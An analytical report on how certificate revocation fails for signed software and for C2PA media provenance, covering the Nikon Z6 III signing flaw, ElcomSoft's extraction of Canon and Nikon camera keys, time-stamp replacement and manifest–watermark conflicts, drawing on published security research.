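Windows used soft fail in such cases and ran the programs without a warning. Its checks on drivers, which run in the most privileged part of the system, could be even weaker. The security company Gen Digital found that Windows loaded drivers for the DirtyMoe malware even though CAs had revoked the stolen certificates used to sign them.

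Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, repeated the work with far more data, most of it from after 2017. Their results are close to the earlier ones:

| | Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates that had signed malware | 111 | 11,797 |
| Share that CAs had revoked | 24% | 18% |
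| Share of revocations checked that had too late a date | 26% (7 of 27) | 24% (322 of 1,354) |

The 2017 sample is too small to show that CAs have become worse at revoking certificates, but the evidence here doesn't suggest that they have improved much. Of some 228,000 malware files signed with certificates from trusted CAs, about 91,000 still passed Microsoft's signature check. CAs now seem more willing to use hard revocation, which accounted for 70% of the revocations that Zhao and colleagues checked. Realtek's problem is also common, since 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign legitimate programs after the theft.

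Revoking a certificate may not stop an abuser from getting another one either. The CA Sectigo revoked two certificates held by one malware group, which then used false identities to get 16 more from Sectigo. Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of those 16. Other abusers reapplied under nearly the same company name, for example by replacing a capital "I" with a lower-case "l".

### Certificates that nobody can revoke

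Zhao and colleagues also describe "ghost certificates", which a CA can no longer revoke. Windows accepts a CRL only if the intermediate CA that issued the certificate also signed the CRL. Under the European rules that some CAs follow, a CA has to destroy an intermediate's private key once the intermediate's certificate expires. After that, the CA cannot sign a new CRL that Windows will accept. The signature on time-stamped malware stays valid, because the whole chain was valid on the day of signing.

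Of 9,725 abused certificates that CAs had not revoked, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions for this. In most of these cases the intermediate certificate had expired, and in 411 the CA had gone out of business. The total will grow as more intermediates expire.

One ghost certificate, issued in 2016, was used to sign more than 60 legitimate programs and then malware, including a file linked to the hacking group APT27 that was signed shortly before the certificate expired. Its CA confirmed that it could not revoke the certificate. Windows blocks that file but still accepts the certificate's signature on other malware.

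## What happens today when a C2PA signer fails?

If someone steals a C2PA signing key, the CA can revoke the certificate, but many validators will never detect the revocation. C2PA makes the online revocation check optional, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's open-source software leaves it off by default. In September 2025 Nikon announced that it would revoke its C2PA certificates because a flaw let one of its cameras sign pictures it had not taken. More than six months later, a C2PA-certified validator still reported the camera's signature on an AI-generated picture as valid.

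Like signed programs, signed photographs depend on time-stamps to stay valid after the signer's certificate expires. According to C2PA's security guidance for version 2.0, time-stamps also let the signer look up its own revocation status when it makes a manifest, so the viewer doesn't have to, and let a CA revoke only the signatures made after a particular date. But these features conflict when the theft of a signing key goes unnoticed, because the status in the manifest was recorded before anyone knew about it.

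### What the specification requires

In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. Most of C2PA's rules on revocation are recommendations or options.

In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA recommends that claim generators, such as cameras and AI services, staple an OCSP response to each manifest. Just before signing, the claim generator queries its CA to check whether its certificate has been revoked, and stores the CA's signed response next to its signature. It should do the same for any intermediate CA certificates it includes. The claim generator's signature does not cover the stapled response, so anybody can remove it.

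C2PA bars claim generators from using CRLs because downloading every CA's full list takes time and a list could be too large to put in a media file. These are good reasons not to embed a CRL in a photograph, but weaker reasons to keep validators from downloading revocation data in advance, which Firefox now does for the whole web. For online checks, C2PA relies on OCSP, which Let's Encrypt has abandoned.

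The rules for validators begin with a requirement to "attempt to discover" whether a CA has revoked any certificate in the chain. The details make much of this optional. For the signer's certificate, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. If the manifest contains a trusted time-stamp and a stapled answer of "good", the validator compares their dates. The time-stamp must be earlier than the answer or fall within the period the answer covers. If it does, the validator may accept the certificate without going online, or it may query the CA as well.
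2. If the stapled answer fits the time-stamp but is "revoked", the validator rejects the manifest.
3. If the manifest has no time-stamp or no suitable stapled answer, the validator may query the CA.
4. If the CA answers "revoked", the validator compares the revocation date with the time-stamp, so that it can still accept signatures from before that date.

A validator that skips the revocation query to the CA records the status "skipped". If it queries the CA but gets no reply, it records "inaccessible", and if the CA does not recognize the certificate, it records "unknown". C2PA classes all three as informational, so the manifest can still count as Trusted. Most browser makers chose the same approach, called soft fail. C2PA's display rules call for a warning when a manifest is not Valid, but not when the validator skipped the revocation check.

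C2PA made the query optional because it can reveal which file someone is checking. If every camera has its own certificate, for example, the CA could learn that someone at a particular network address is looking at a picture from a particular camera.

The rules are even looser for time-stamping authorities (TSAs). C2PA does not require anyone to check, at signing or at validation, whether a CA has revoked a TSA's certificate. A thief with both a camera's key and a TSA's key could sign a forgery today and date it to any day on which both certificates were valid, including a day before the theft. After the CA revoked the TSA's certificate, a validator that follows only the required steps would still accept the time-stamp. To prevent this, C2PA would have to remove the TSA's trust anchor from the TSA list, which would also affect any other TSA under the same anchor.

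### Changes between versions 2.2 and 2.4

Version 2.2 of the specification appeared in May 2025 and version 2.3 in December. C2PA had somewhat different revocation rules in the earlier version:

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stapled answer is "good" and fits the time-stamp | Validator accepts the certificate | Validator accepts it or also queries the CA |
| CA answers an online query with "unknown" | Validator rejects the manifest | Validator records the answer |
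| Validator skips the query or gets no reply | Validator records this | Validator records this |
| CA has revoked the TSA's certificate | No check required | No check required |

The change to stapled answers is an improvement because a validator can now check for a revocation that happened after signing, though it doesn't have to. The change to "unknown" weakens the rules. DigiNotar's intruder made certificates that were missing from the company's records, and a responder could well answer "unknown" about one of these. A validator following version 2.2 would reject a manifest signed with that certificate, but one following version 2.3 doesn't have to.

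Version 2.4 followed in April 2026. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, whose study had criticised the revocation rules, it addressed none of their concerns.

### A key stolen on 1 March

A made-up case shows how these rules work together. A thief copies a camera maker's signing key on 1 March. The maker discovers the theft on 1 May and tells its CA, which revokes the certificate the same day and sets the revocation date to 1 March. Someone then checks three pictures on 1 June:

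- an honest photograph from 1 February, with a time-stamp and a stapled answer of "good"
- a forgery from 1 April, also with a time-stamp and a stapled "good"
- a forgery from 10 May, with a time-stamp but no stapled answer

The April forgery's stapled answer is genuine, because the thief asked the CA about the certificate in April, before the CA knew about the theft. The thief can get time-stamps just as easily. But an April answer does not work for the May forgery, because the time-stamp of 10 May falls after the period the answer covers.

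C2PA does not publish this example. The results below are derived from the text of the specification, assuming that the certificate has not expired and everything else about the manifests is in order:

| What the validator does | Honest photograph, 1 February | Forgery, 1 April | Forgery, 10 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never queries the CA | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, and records "skipped" |
| Queries the CA only if there is no suitable stapled answer | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
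| Always queries the CA, and compares the revocation date with the time-stamp | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Always queries the CA, and follows version 2.3 word for word | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

A validator that never goes online accepts all three pictures. Version 2.2 did not provide for an online query when the stapled answer was good, so even a careful validator that followed it would have accepted the April forgery. That forgery will pass the same checks even if the thief first publishes it in December.

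Only a validator that always queries the CA and compares the dates gets all three right, and only if the CA chose the right revocation date. To do that, the CA has to know when the abuse began, as with signed malware. If the CA had used 1 May, when the maker discovered the theft, this validator would have accepted the April forgery too.

The last row of the table probably reflects a drafting mistake in the specification. For an online query, the specification requires the time-stamp to fall within the period that the CA's new answer covers. An answer from 1 June may cover only a few days in June, so a photograph time-stamped in February cannot meet this requirement. Read literally, the rule would reject almost every old photograph after an online check, even if the CA never revoked the certificate. The rule for stapled answers avoids this by also allowing time-stamps from before the answer.

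Software developers have had to interpret these rules. Adobe's *c2pa 0.85.1*, a release of the Rust library that the Content Authenticity Initiative maintains, accepts a "good" answer if the signature is older than the answer, wherever the answer came from. It also accepts a signature made before the revocation date, but only if the CA gives a reason for the revocation. If the CA leaves out the reason, the library treats the certificate as revoked from the start, which could invalidate years of legitimately signed photographs.

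The library queries the CA only if a developer turns on one of two options, both listed as off by default in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference*. With the simpler option, the library queries the CA only if the manifest has no stapled answer. The code of Adobe's *c2pa 0.85.2* confirms that a stapled "good" prevents the query, so the April forgery would pass even with this option on. With the other option, the library queries the CA first and uses the stapled answer only if the query is inconclusive. It should then judge all three pictures correctly, provided that the CA gives a reason.

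### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Owners could register with the company's authenticity service and load a certificate onto the camera. The feature was officially in beta but open to the public.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. The camera can combine several exposures into one picture. It accepted an exposure from another Z6 III that had no certificate, then signed the result as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that his first test picture, which showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!", passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify tool. The camera was a deceived signer, as Horshack had not broken the encryption or taken the key out of the camera.

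Later in September he used the same weakness to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet. The signed image was a digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. He explained in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* that the colours were wrong because he had not yet written the software to convert them properly.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the suspension only stopped owners from installing new certificates. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. An owner who wanted to sign forgeries could therefore keep the certificate by not connecting the camera.

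Nikon therefore also announced, in an email to registered users, that it would revoke every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. It added that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their credentials too. The decision was relatively easy for Nikon because the service had been running for a few weeks at most. It would be much harder for a phone maker whose customers had been signing pictures for years.

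### Why the revocation had so little effect

Nikon switched off its online verification for all its cameras, but other sites, which it did not control, still accepted the false pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. PetaPixel explained that the validation software could check for revocation but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed, as they should. He asked the developers of c2patool, a command-line program for reading manifests, to run the check by default.

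Horshack thought Nikon had done "everything they possibly could" after the discovery. The heise column was harsher about the earlier mistakes, and suggested that camera makers check one another's firmware for such gaps before release. It also said the harm was likely to be minor, since few people used the system yet. None of the reports describes anyone using the flaw to deceive the public.

Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation of the certificates to November 2025, but September fits the evidence better. Nikon sent its email in September, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported the decision. More importantly, Horshack's pictures were already failing the forced check when PetaPixel wrote about it that month. Golaszewski and colleagues also write that they tested the AI picture "over six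 months later", but their paper is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the beginning of November. Nikon may have revoked some certificates later than others, but the November date is probably a mistake.

In that later test, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. C2PA had certified both tools. Neither reported the revocation, so even a user who saw the correct result would not have learned that Nikon had withdrawn the certificate.

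### An independent security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues used the Nikon picture as one example in a much broader study of version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several validators, and pictures from Google's Pixel 10 phone. Their shorter white paper extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4. Most of the eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, runs an image-forensics service and has been examining C2PA since 2021.

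They judged C2PA against five security goals, two from its own specification and three that they considered essential for any provenance system. They concluded that it met none of them:

| Goal | Whose goal | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the manifest | C2PA's | Validators may accept a stolen key after its revocation |
| Validators detect changes to the protected part of the file | C2PA's | The same |
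| The claim generator and the validator agree on the time-stamp | The researchers' | Anyone can replace the time-stamp |
| Validators with the same version and trust lists agree with each other | The researchers' | Certified validators contradict each other |
| Validators detect changes to any part of the file | The researchers' | Parts of the file can be outside the signature's protection |

Whether C2PA meets its own two goals depends on how one treats stolen keys. In the notice for their February 2026 talk, Golaszewski and Krawetz still credited C2PA with making changes to its assertions detectable. This is true as long as the key is secret, because nobody else can change an assertion without breaking the signature. But someone who steals the key can rewrite the manifest and sign it again, and a validator that ignores revocation will not detect the change.

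The usual remedy for a stolen signing key is to revoke its certificate, but C2PA lets validators ignore the revocation. The researchers' objection to this holds whether or not the problem counts as a failure to detect tampering. One could argue that it doesn't, because every signature system is vulnerable to a stolen key.

### Replacing a time-stamp

The finding about time-stamps comes from Golaszewski and colleagues' formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, which they describe as the first. They used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that takes what one participant in an exchange has seen and works out what the others could have done. If the validator has seen a particular manifest, for instance, the program looks for every kind of exchange that could have led to it, including those in which an attacker interfered. The analysis showed that the claim generator and the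 validator must agree on the assertions but may disagree about the time-stamp.

A time-stamping authority can only time-stamp a signature that already exists, so the signed data cannot contain the time-stamp or refer to it. Anyone with the file can therefore remove the original time-stamp and get a new one for the same signature. The researchers replaced the time-stamp on a real picture, and validators displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original.

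An honest TSA certifies only the present time, so a replacement time-stamp can make a picture look newer but not older. It would not help the thief in the example above date a forgery to February, but someone could use it to discredit the honest February photograph. If they replaced the photograph's time-stamp with one from June, a validator that queried the CA would treat the signature as made after the theft and reject the photograph. If the new time-stamp were issued after the certificate expired, even an offline validator would reject the photograph, because the time-stamp would fall outside the certificate's validity period.

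The attacker could also delete the manifest, but a photograph that fails validation may look more suspicious than one without credentials. The owner can answer the accusation by producing a copy with the original time-stamp, if one still exists.

Since version 2.2, C2PA has let a claim generator state its own time of signing in the part of the manifest that the signature protects, so nobody can replace that date in this way. A large gap between this date and the time-stamp would be a sign of tampering. However, validators don't have to check the claimed time, and those that do only check that it falls within the certificate's validity period and is not later than the time-stamp. A failed check produces only an informational result. A thief with the key can also write any date there. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting time-stamped assertions inside the signed data, where nobody could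 replace them unnoticed.

### Contradictory validators and altered locations

Golaszewski and colleagues found pictures other than the Nikon one that passed validation in one tool and failed in another. Some tools also gave conflicting results on whether AI had made a picture. The researchers blame missing version information, rules that leave too much to the validator, and a certification process that does not examine source code.

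The specification makes some disagreement between validators likely. A C2PA validator needs to support only one version of the specification, and it may treat any part of a manifest it does not recognise as absent. Two validators that support different versions can therefore both follow the rules and report different results for the same file. Different trust lists can have the same effect. The researchers' standard requires agreement only between validators that use the same version and the same trust lists.

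The altered location in a Pixel photograph has a different cause. C2PA lets a claim generator exclude parts of a file from the hash so that people can remove private data, such as a location, without breaking the signature, but this also lets them change the data. The researchers would instead protect the whole file and use additional signatures to authorise removals.

Validators already have some of the information they need to warn users. The specification defines a status code for files whose hash excludes more than the manifest. This code is informational too, so a validator can record it and still show a false location on a map.

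### Signatures that expired with their certificates

Validators now reject some honest files. The Arizona picture that stopped validating within a year, for example, failed in both the Verify tool and Adobe's Inspect. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and that similar rules apply to some financial records (25 months) and political advertisements (two years). A signature that cannot be verified for that long is of little use as evidence.

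C2PA intends manifests to last much longer. In the specification's example, a signed photograph's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". When C2PA announced that it would freeze its interim trust list, it promised that content signed while a certificate was valid would always count as valid under the older trust model.

Both promises depend on a time-stamp, which C2PA recommends but does not require. The older files also need a validator that still uses the older list. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute the failures only partly to expired certificates, so time-stamps alone might not have prevented every failure.

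### What C2PA has changed

Golaszewski and colleagues report that Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporate some of their suggestions. For example, they had complained that a manifest did not show which version of the specification it followed. Version 2.3 lets a claim generator include the version number and a validator record which version and trust list it used. C2PA also lists clearer handling of OCSP responses among the changes. But the new fields and the online revocation check are optional, and the time-stamp can still be replaced.

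C2PA's published principles limit the specification to checking whether provenance information is correctly formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, not whether it is "good" or "bad". This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a signature to prove that a scene is real. It does not justify accepting a signature from a key that its owner has reported stolen, because the question in that case is who signed the file.

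The privacy argument for optional checks is stronger. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require revocation checks that do not reveal what anyone is viewing, and they argue that CRLs would do this better than OCSP. A validator that downloads a CA's whole list does not disclose which certificate it is checking. They advise against relying on C2PA credentials for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence until C2PA requires such checks.

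## Where does the comparison between websites and media break down?

Mandatory revocation checks would close a gap in C2PA that browsers also left open for years. Other problems with signed media have no close counterpart on the web. A CA can test whether an applicant controls bank.example, but once a picture exists, nobody can test whether a camera recorded a real scene, and the person holding the camera may also be the forger. But a picture is still usable when its signature fails, so cutting off a failed signer does less damage than on the web.

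### What outsiders can check

To test control of a domain, a CA typically asks the applicant to publish a random value there. Only someone who controls the domain, or has hijacked its traffic, can do this, and the CA can repeat the test at any time. The moment a photograph records has passed, so a validator has only the pixels and the signature to check. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that C2PA software on an untrusted device can attest only that it received certain pixels and signed them, not that they came from the camera's sensor. The paper proposes encrypting the data between the sensor and the processor and signing it in a protected part of the device. That would make it harder to inject a picture into a camera, but someone could still use the camera to photograph a screen.

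The operator of an AI service is in a much better position than a camera maker to vouch for a manifest, because the operator knows that a picture generated on its own servers is synthetic. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that Microsoft could vouch for a manifest's accuracy if it had both generated and signed the picture online. They do not think this is possible for an ordinary offline camera.

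Websites also have owners who can recognise a false certificate. Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered for 1.1.1.1, though it was slow to check for others. A camera maker can also recognise a certificate it never requested, but it cannot recognise a false picture signed by one of its own cameras, because it has no list of the genuine ones. Someone who lives on the supposedly flooded street may know that it was dry, but can recognise the picture as false only if they happen to see it. For captured scenes, media therefore fare worse than websites on both counts.

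### How Canon's and Nikon's cameras gave up their keys

A bank has a strong reason to protect its website's key, because a thief would use it against the bank's customers. By contrast, a camera's owner may want to sign a forgery, and can take the camera apart in private for as long as they like. Canon and Nikon both sold cameras that authenticated their own pictures well before C2PA existed, and the Russian security company ElcomSoft broke both systems.

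Canon introduced its verification kit in 2002. The Associated Press used the system, which could also check photographs offered as evidence, according to Computerworld. Sklyarov (2011), in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, a talk by the ElcomSoft analyst who broke it, explains how the second version worked:

1. The camera divided the picture file into four parts and computed a hash of each.
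2. It combined these hashes with a secret 256-bit key to produce short authentication codes, which it added to the file.
3. Canon's kit verified the codes when someone later checked the picture.

Checking this code required the same secret key that produced it, unlike checking a public-key signature. All cameras of one model also shared a key, except for the last 32 bits, which came from the individual camera's number. Anyone could read that number in the picture's metadata, so a forger who extracted the key from one camera could imitate every camera of that model.

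In the third version, Canon gave each camera a unique secret. Sklyarov found that the secret from one camera was enough to forge data for any other, apparently because a forger could combine it with the other camera's number. He extracted the keys by copying and analysing the cameras' internal software, with help from a hobbyist project for modifying Canon cameras. ElcomSoft then published forgeries that Canon's own kit accepted, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon.

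Nikon's system used public-key signatures, so its checking software did not need the private key. The camera hashed the image and the metadata separately and signed both hashes. But the private key was stored inside the camera, and Katalov (2011) reported in *Nikon Image Authentication System* that ElcomSoft had extracted it. He wrote that this invalidated the signatures of all nine then-current Nikon models with the feature. To recover, Nikon would have had to redesign how its cameras stored the key, create a new key, and update its checking software to reject the old one. The updated software would also have rejected honest pictures signed with the old key.

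Neither company announced a repair. Sklyarov had reported the flaw to Canon in September 2010 and thought that Canon could do nothing for existing models. In *Alteration of image originality verification data*, Canon acknowledged that its kits might accept retouched pictures as authentic, and told worried customers to contact support. Nikon published a similar notice in July 2011, which The Digital Picture reproduces in *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011). Official security certification had not helped either. IPA, a Japanese government agency, certified Canon's system in 2007 and did not withdraw the certificate until July 2011, more than nine months after Sklyarov's report.

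C2PA has improved on these designs, since a CA can revoke a camera's certificate and modern devices can keep keys in protected hardware. But a dishonest owner can misuse a key without extracting it, as DigiNotar's intruder did. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of a PC usually has administrator rights, and so can modify the program that writes the manifest or have another program use the key. Phones are easier to secure, because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the built-in restrictions and can attest that the signing program is unmodified. But the owner of a Nikon Z6 III could get a false picture signed just by using an ordinary camera feature.

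In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-authoring a proposal some fifteen years earlier to use a hash chain to limit the damage from a stolen key. Each record in the chain includes a hash of the one before, so a thief cannot insert a forgery among older records without being detected. The chain does not stop an owner from adding a forgery at the end.

### A missing badge instead of a blocked page

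When a browser rejects a certificate, the user cannot easily open the page, but a picture whose manifest is rejected can still be viewed and at most loses a badge. A failed signer should therefore be easier to remove than a failed certificate authority. The Dutch government and Symantec's customers needed time to replace their certificates because their services would otherwise have stopped working. Losing a badge causes no comparable disruption, though a photographer who needs it as evidence may suffer a real loss.

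Removing a signer protects viewers of media less than it protects visitors to websites, because a forger whose signature no longer works can publish the picture without one, and it will look like most other pictures online. Young and colleagues say that people may become more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media become common. That would make a missing signature more informative, but it could also discredit honest footage, such as a bystander's recording of human rights abuses on a phone without C2PA.

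An organisation that refuses unsigned pictures can get closer to what a browser does. If a news agency accepts only signed files from its photographers, a forger has to defeat the signature or get the picture in by another route. Social networks generally accept both signed and unsigned files.

Many more companies also decide what users see. A few browser makers could end trust in Symantec for most of the web, but social networks, news sites and app developers each choose whether to check manifests and how to display the results. In February 2026, Young and colleagues posted one AI picture with Content Credentials on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the user posting the picture had opted in, which a forger would not do.

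This makes it harder to protect everyone at once than it is on the web. But a newsroom can reject a signer without waiting for anyone else. It doesn't have Google's worry that users would blame Chrome if Chrome alone blocked sites with Symantec certificates.

### Hours of harm and years of storage

Web encryption protects data only while it travels between two computers. Thomson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis*, contrast this "transmission security" with the "object security" that a file needs while people store, copy and share it. A media forger may need a signature to work only once, whereas an attacker with a false website certificate has to keep using it on new connections, and each browser that receives the revocation blocks the attack for its user.

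A false picture of a flooded polling station, published on the morning of an election, only has to convince people until the polls close. CAs took a median of 38 days to revoke code-signing certificates after antivirus products detected the signed malware, and a C2PA signer that reacted ten times faster would still be days too late.

Late revocation is still useful to an archive or a court, because anyone who kept the picture can check it again years later. A browser's connection to a false website usually leaves the user nothing to re-examine. Revocation therefore works less well for media than for websites when decisions are urgent, but better when there is time to correct them. Later correction requires a time-stamp, revocation data that remain available for years, and someone who repeats the check.

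### "A camera took this" and "AI made this"

A manifest can carry either of these statements, but people attack them in different ways:

| | "A camera took this" | "AI made this" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack | Attach a false manifest | Remove the true manifest |
| Does the attacker need a failed signer? | Yes, to get a Trusted result | No |
| Can revocation help? | Yes, if it reaches the validator in time | No, because there is no signature left to reject |
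| Who could check the statement independently? | Usually nobody | The AI service, if it kept records or added a watermark |

The history of certificate authorities is therefore mostly relevant to claims of camera capture. Even perfect CAs would not stop people from removing AI labels. To identify AI images after the manifest is gone, AI companies rely on watermarks, which are faint patterns in the pixels that a detector can find. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes measuring a signal's durability as the probability that it can still be recovered after the changes a file is likely to undergo before it reaches viewers. By this measure, a good watermark does much better than a manifest. But many AI services do not add one. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He et al., 2026) cites a survey that found adequate watermarking in only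 38% of AI image generators. Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks with little visible damage to the picture.

### Making real pictures look synthetic

A forger may also want to attach an AI label to a real photograph. Young and colleagues call it a "reversal" attack when someone makes authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic.

To discredit a real photograph, an attacker can open it in an AI editing tool and make a trivial change, such as erasing a pebble. The tool signs an accurate manifest recording that AI modified part of the picture. A website that reduces this to "AI-generated" or "AI-modified" casts doubt on the whole photograph. No signer has failed, so neither revocation nor a better CA would help. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers the original picture and the region that changed.

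The opposite attack does resemble a CA failure. The attacker removes the manifest and watermark from an AI picture, takes a screenshot, and signs it as a camera photograph with a key stolen from someone's device. As with any stolen key, the validator displays the false record unless it has received a report of the theft.

Young and colleagues also examined whether it would help to combine a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint (a compact description that stays similar after small edits). For media that a service had generated and signed online, they listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might get after attacks or errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the service had signed. All 20 required an exact match between the file and a signed manifest, so a watermark or fingerprint alone was never enough. The manifest could be attached to the file or stored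 in a database that the watermark pointed to.

### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

Nemecek and colleagues tested what happens when a manifest and a watermark contradict each other. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and embedded a 256-bit watermark in each. They then signed two versions of every picture, one with a manifest that recorded AI as its creator and one with a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. Both versions passed the signature check and still had a detectable watermark. When they submitted one of these pictures to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool, it displayed whatever was in the attached manifest, because it does not look for watermarks.

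They proposed a simple joint check, which flags a file if it has an AI watermark and a valid manifest with no AI disclosure. The detector counts a watermark as present if at least 192 of the 256 bits (75%) match. An unmarked picture should match about 128 by chance. The watermark survived compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot, with at least 90% of the bits matching in every picture. The joint check classified all 3,500 test files correctly.

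This shows that the comparison is easy to make, but not that the check would work as well outside the laboratory. Nemecek and colleagues used a single, very robust watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection. They also wrote the misleading manifests themselves and signed them with a certificate on no trust list, so Verify warned about the unknown issuer. They argue that someone could get the same result with a trusted certificate by editing an AI picture in a program such as Photoshop, but they did not test this.

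All their pictures were synthetic, so whenever the watermark and the manifest disagreed, the watermark was right. An attacker could produce the same disagreement with a real photograph by copying an AI watermark onto it. This would alter the pixels so that they no longer matched the original manifest, and the attacker would then sign the file again as a photograph. The joint check would classify the photograph as fake. Young and colleagues consider copying a watermark from one file to another difficult but possible. A validator can safely report the contradiction, but it needs other evidence to decide which signal is false.

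### Does provenance only need to make deception harder?

Defenders of provenance can reply that it does not have to stop every forger to be useful, because most people who spread false pictures could not extract a key from a camera. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, but they still see value in these methods against less skilled attackers.

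Raising the cost of forgery helps less when a forger can reuse a successful attack many times. Suppose breaking a signer costs F, each forgery afterwards costs c, and the forger can make n forgeries before validators stop accepting the signer. The average cost of a forgery is then F/n + c. If, hypothetically, the break costs $50,000 and each forgery $1, ten forgeries cost $5,001 each but 10,000 cost only $6 each. ElcomSoft needed expertise to get Canon's keys, but it could then sign any number of pictures, and Canon had no way to cut off existing cameras. Quick revocation reduces n, so the argument about raising forgers' costs holds only if revocation works.

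A forger can avoid even this by publishing unsigned pictures, unless the audience is more suspicious of them. The argument is therefore strongest for news agencies, insurers and courts that can insist on a signature, and weakest for social media. Young and colleagues report an internal Microsoft analysis of 14 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. For some of these harms, the expected benefit of each method was low. They do not say which harms, and the benefits were expected rather than measured.

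Experiments that show people a mixture of signed and unsigned pictures, some real and some false, could provide better evidence. They would support the defence if credentials led people to believe fewer forgeries without rejecting more real unsigned pictures. An insurer could compare fraudulent claims before and after it began to require signed photographs, and check whether the fraud had merely moved to competitors. Researchers could also track the price of stolen signing keys and how long they remain usable. If forgers can buy a working key cheaply and use it for months, provenance has not made deception much harder.

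## Who checks provenance signers, and who can remove one?

C2PA decides which products may sign media as trusted and which CAs may certify them. Since June 2025 it has done so through a conformance program, which accepts products largely based on what their makers write about them. C2PA can also remove a product or a CA, but several of its member companies make products that sign media.

Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any CA and ask for a place on the interim trust list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. Under the program that replaced this arrangement, a CA on the official list may issue signing certificates only for products that C2PA has approved.

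### From application to approval

An applicant signs a legal agreement with C2PA, sends in diagrams and documents, and answers questions from the program's staff. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes what each kind of applicant has to show:

- The maker of a claim generator explains how the product creates and stores its keys and how it resists misconfiguration and abuse.
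- The maker of a validator shows that it gives correct results under the specification.
- A CA shows that it meets the Certificate Policy, C2PA's rules for issuing signing certificates.

C2PA's Steering Committee governs its conformance program, and a smaller group, the Conformance Task Force, runs it. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk in which Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design the program, explained this structure. C2PA publishes searchable lists of the approved products and CAs.

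At least two CAs, DigiCert and SSL.com, were on the list for signers by March 2026 (Wondrasek, *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, 2026). SSL.com announced its place in September 2025 (*SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA*, 2025). Other CAs have been preparing to issue certificates. TrustAsia, a CA in Shanghai, published its rules for C2PA certificates in May 2026 and refers users to C2PA's website to get its root certificates.

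### Two assurance levels

C2PA gives each approved generator a maximum assurance level, which indicates how confident a viewer can be that the product's signatures reflect its intended behaviour. The program launched with two of its four planned levels. Level 1 has more flexible requirements. Level 2 requires hardware protection for the key. It also requires fresh evidence, each time a device requests a certificate, that nobody has tampered with the device.

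TrustAsia's *亚洲诚信C2PA证书电子认证业务规则* (2026), its practice statement for C2PA certificates, shows how this works for something like a phone camera at Level 2:

1. C2PA lists the camera app as "conformant", with a record number and a maximum level.
2. TrustAsia checks that the maker legally exists, that its representative may act for it, and that the app is on C2PA's list.
3. Each phone generates its own key pair and sends the public key to TrustAsia, along with attestation reports. These are measurements of the phone's state, signed by a key built into its hardware.
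4. TrustAsia verifies the reports and issues a certificate that lasts at most 90 days. A Level 1 certificate can last 366 days.

The certificate contains the product's record number and an extension for the assurance level. The extension's value is 1.3.6.1.4.1.62558.3.10 for Level 1 and 1.3.6.1.4.1.62558.3.20 for Level 2. The certificate names the product but not the individual phone, which protects the owner's privacy, perhaps by design.

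A validator can read the level from the certificate, but viewers see it only if the validator displays it. Young and colleagues recommend that developers explore ways to keep people from relying too much on signatures with a low level. A high level doesn't guarantee that an image is authentic, either. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated picture that carried a signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, a Level 2 product, and was labelled as an unedited photograph.

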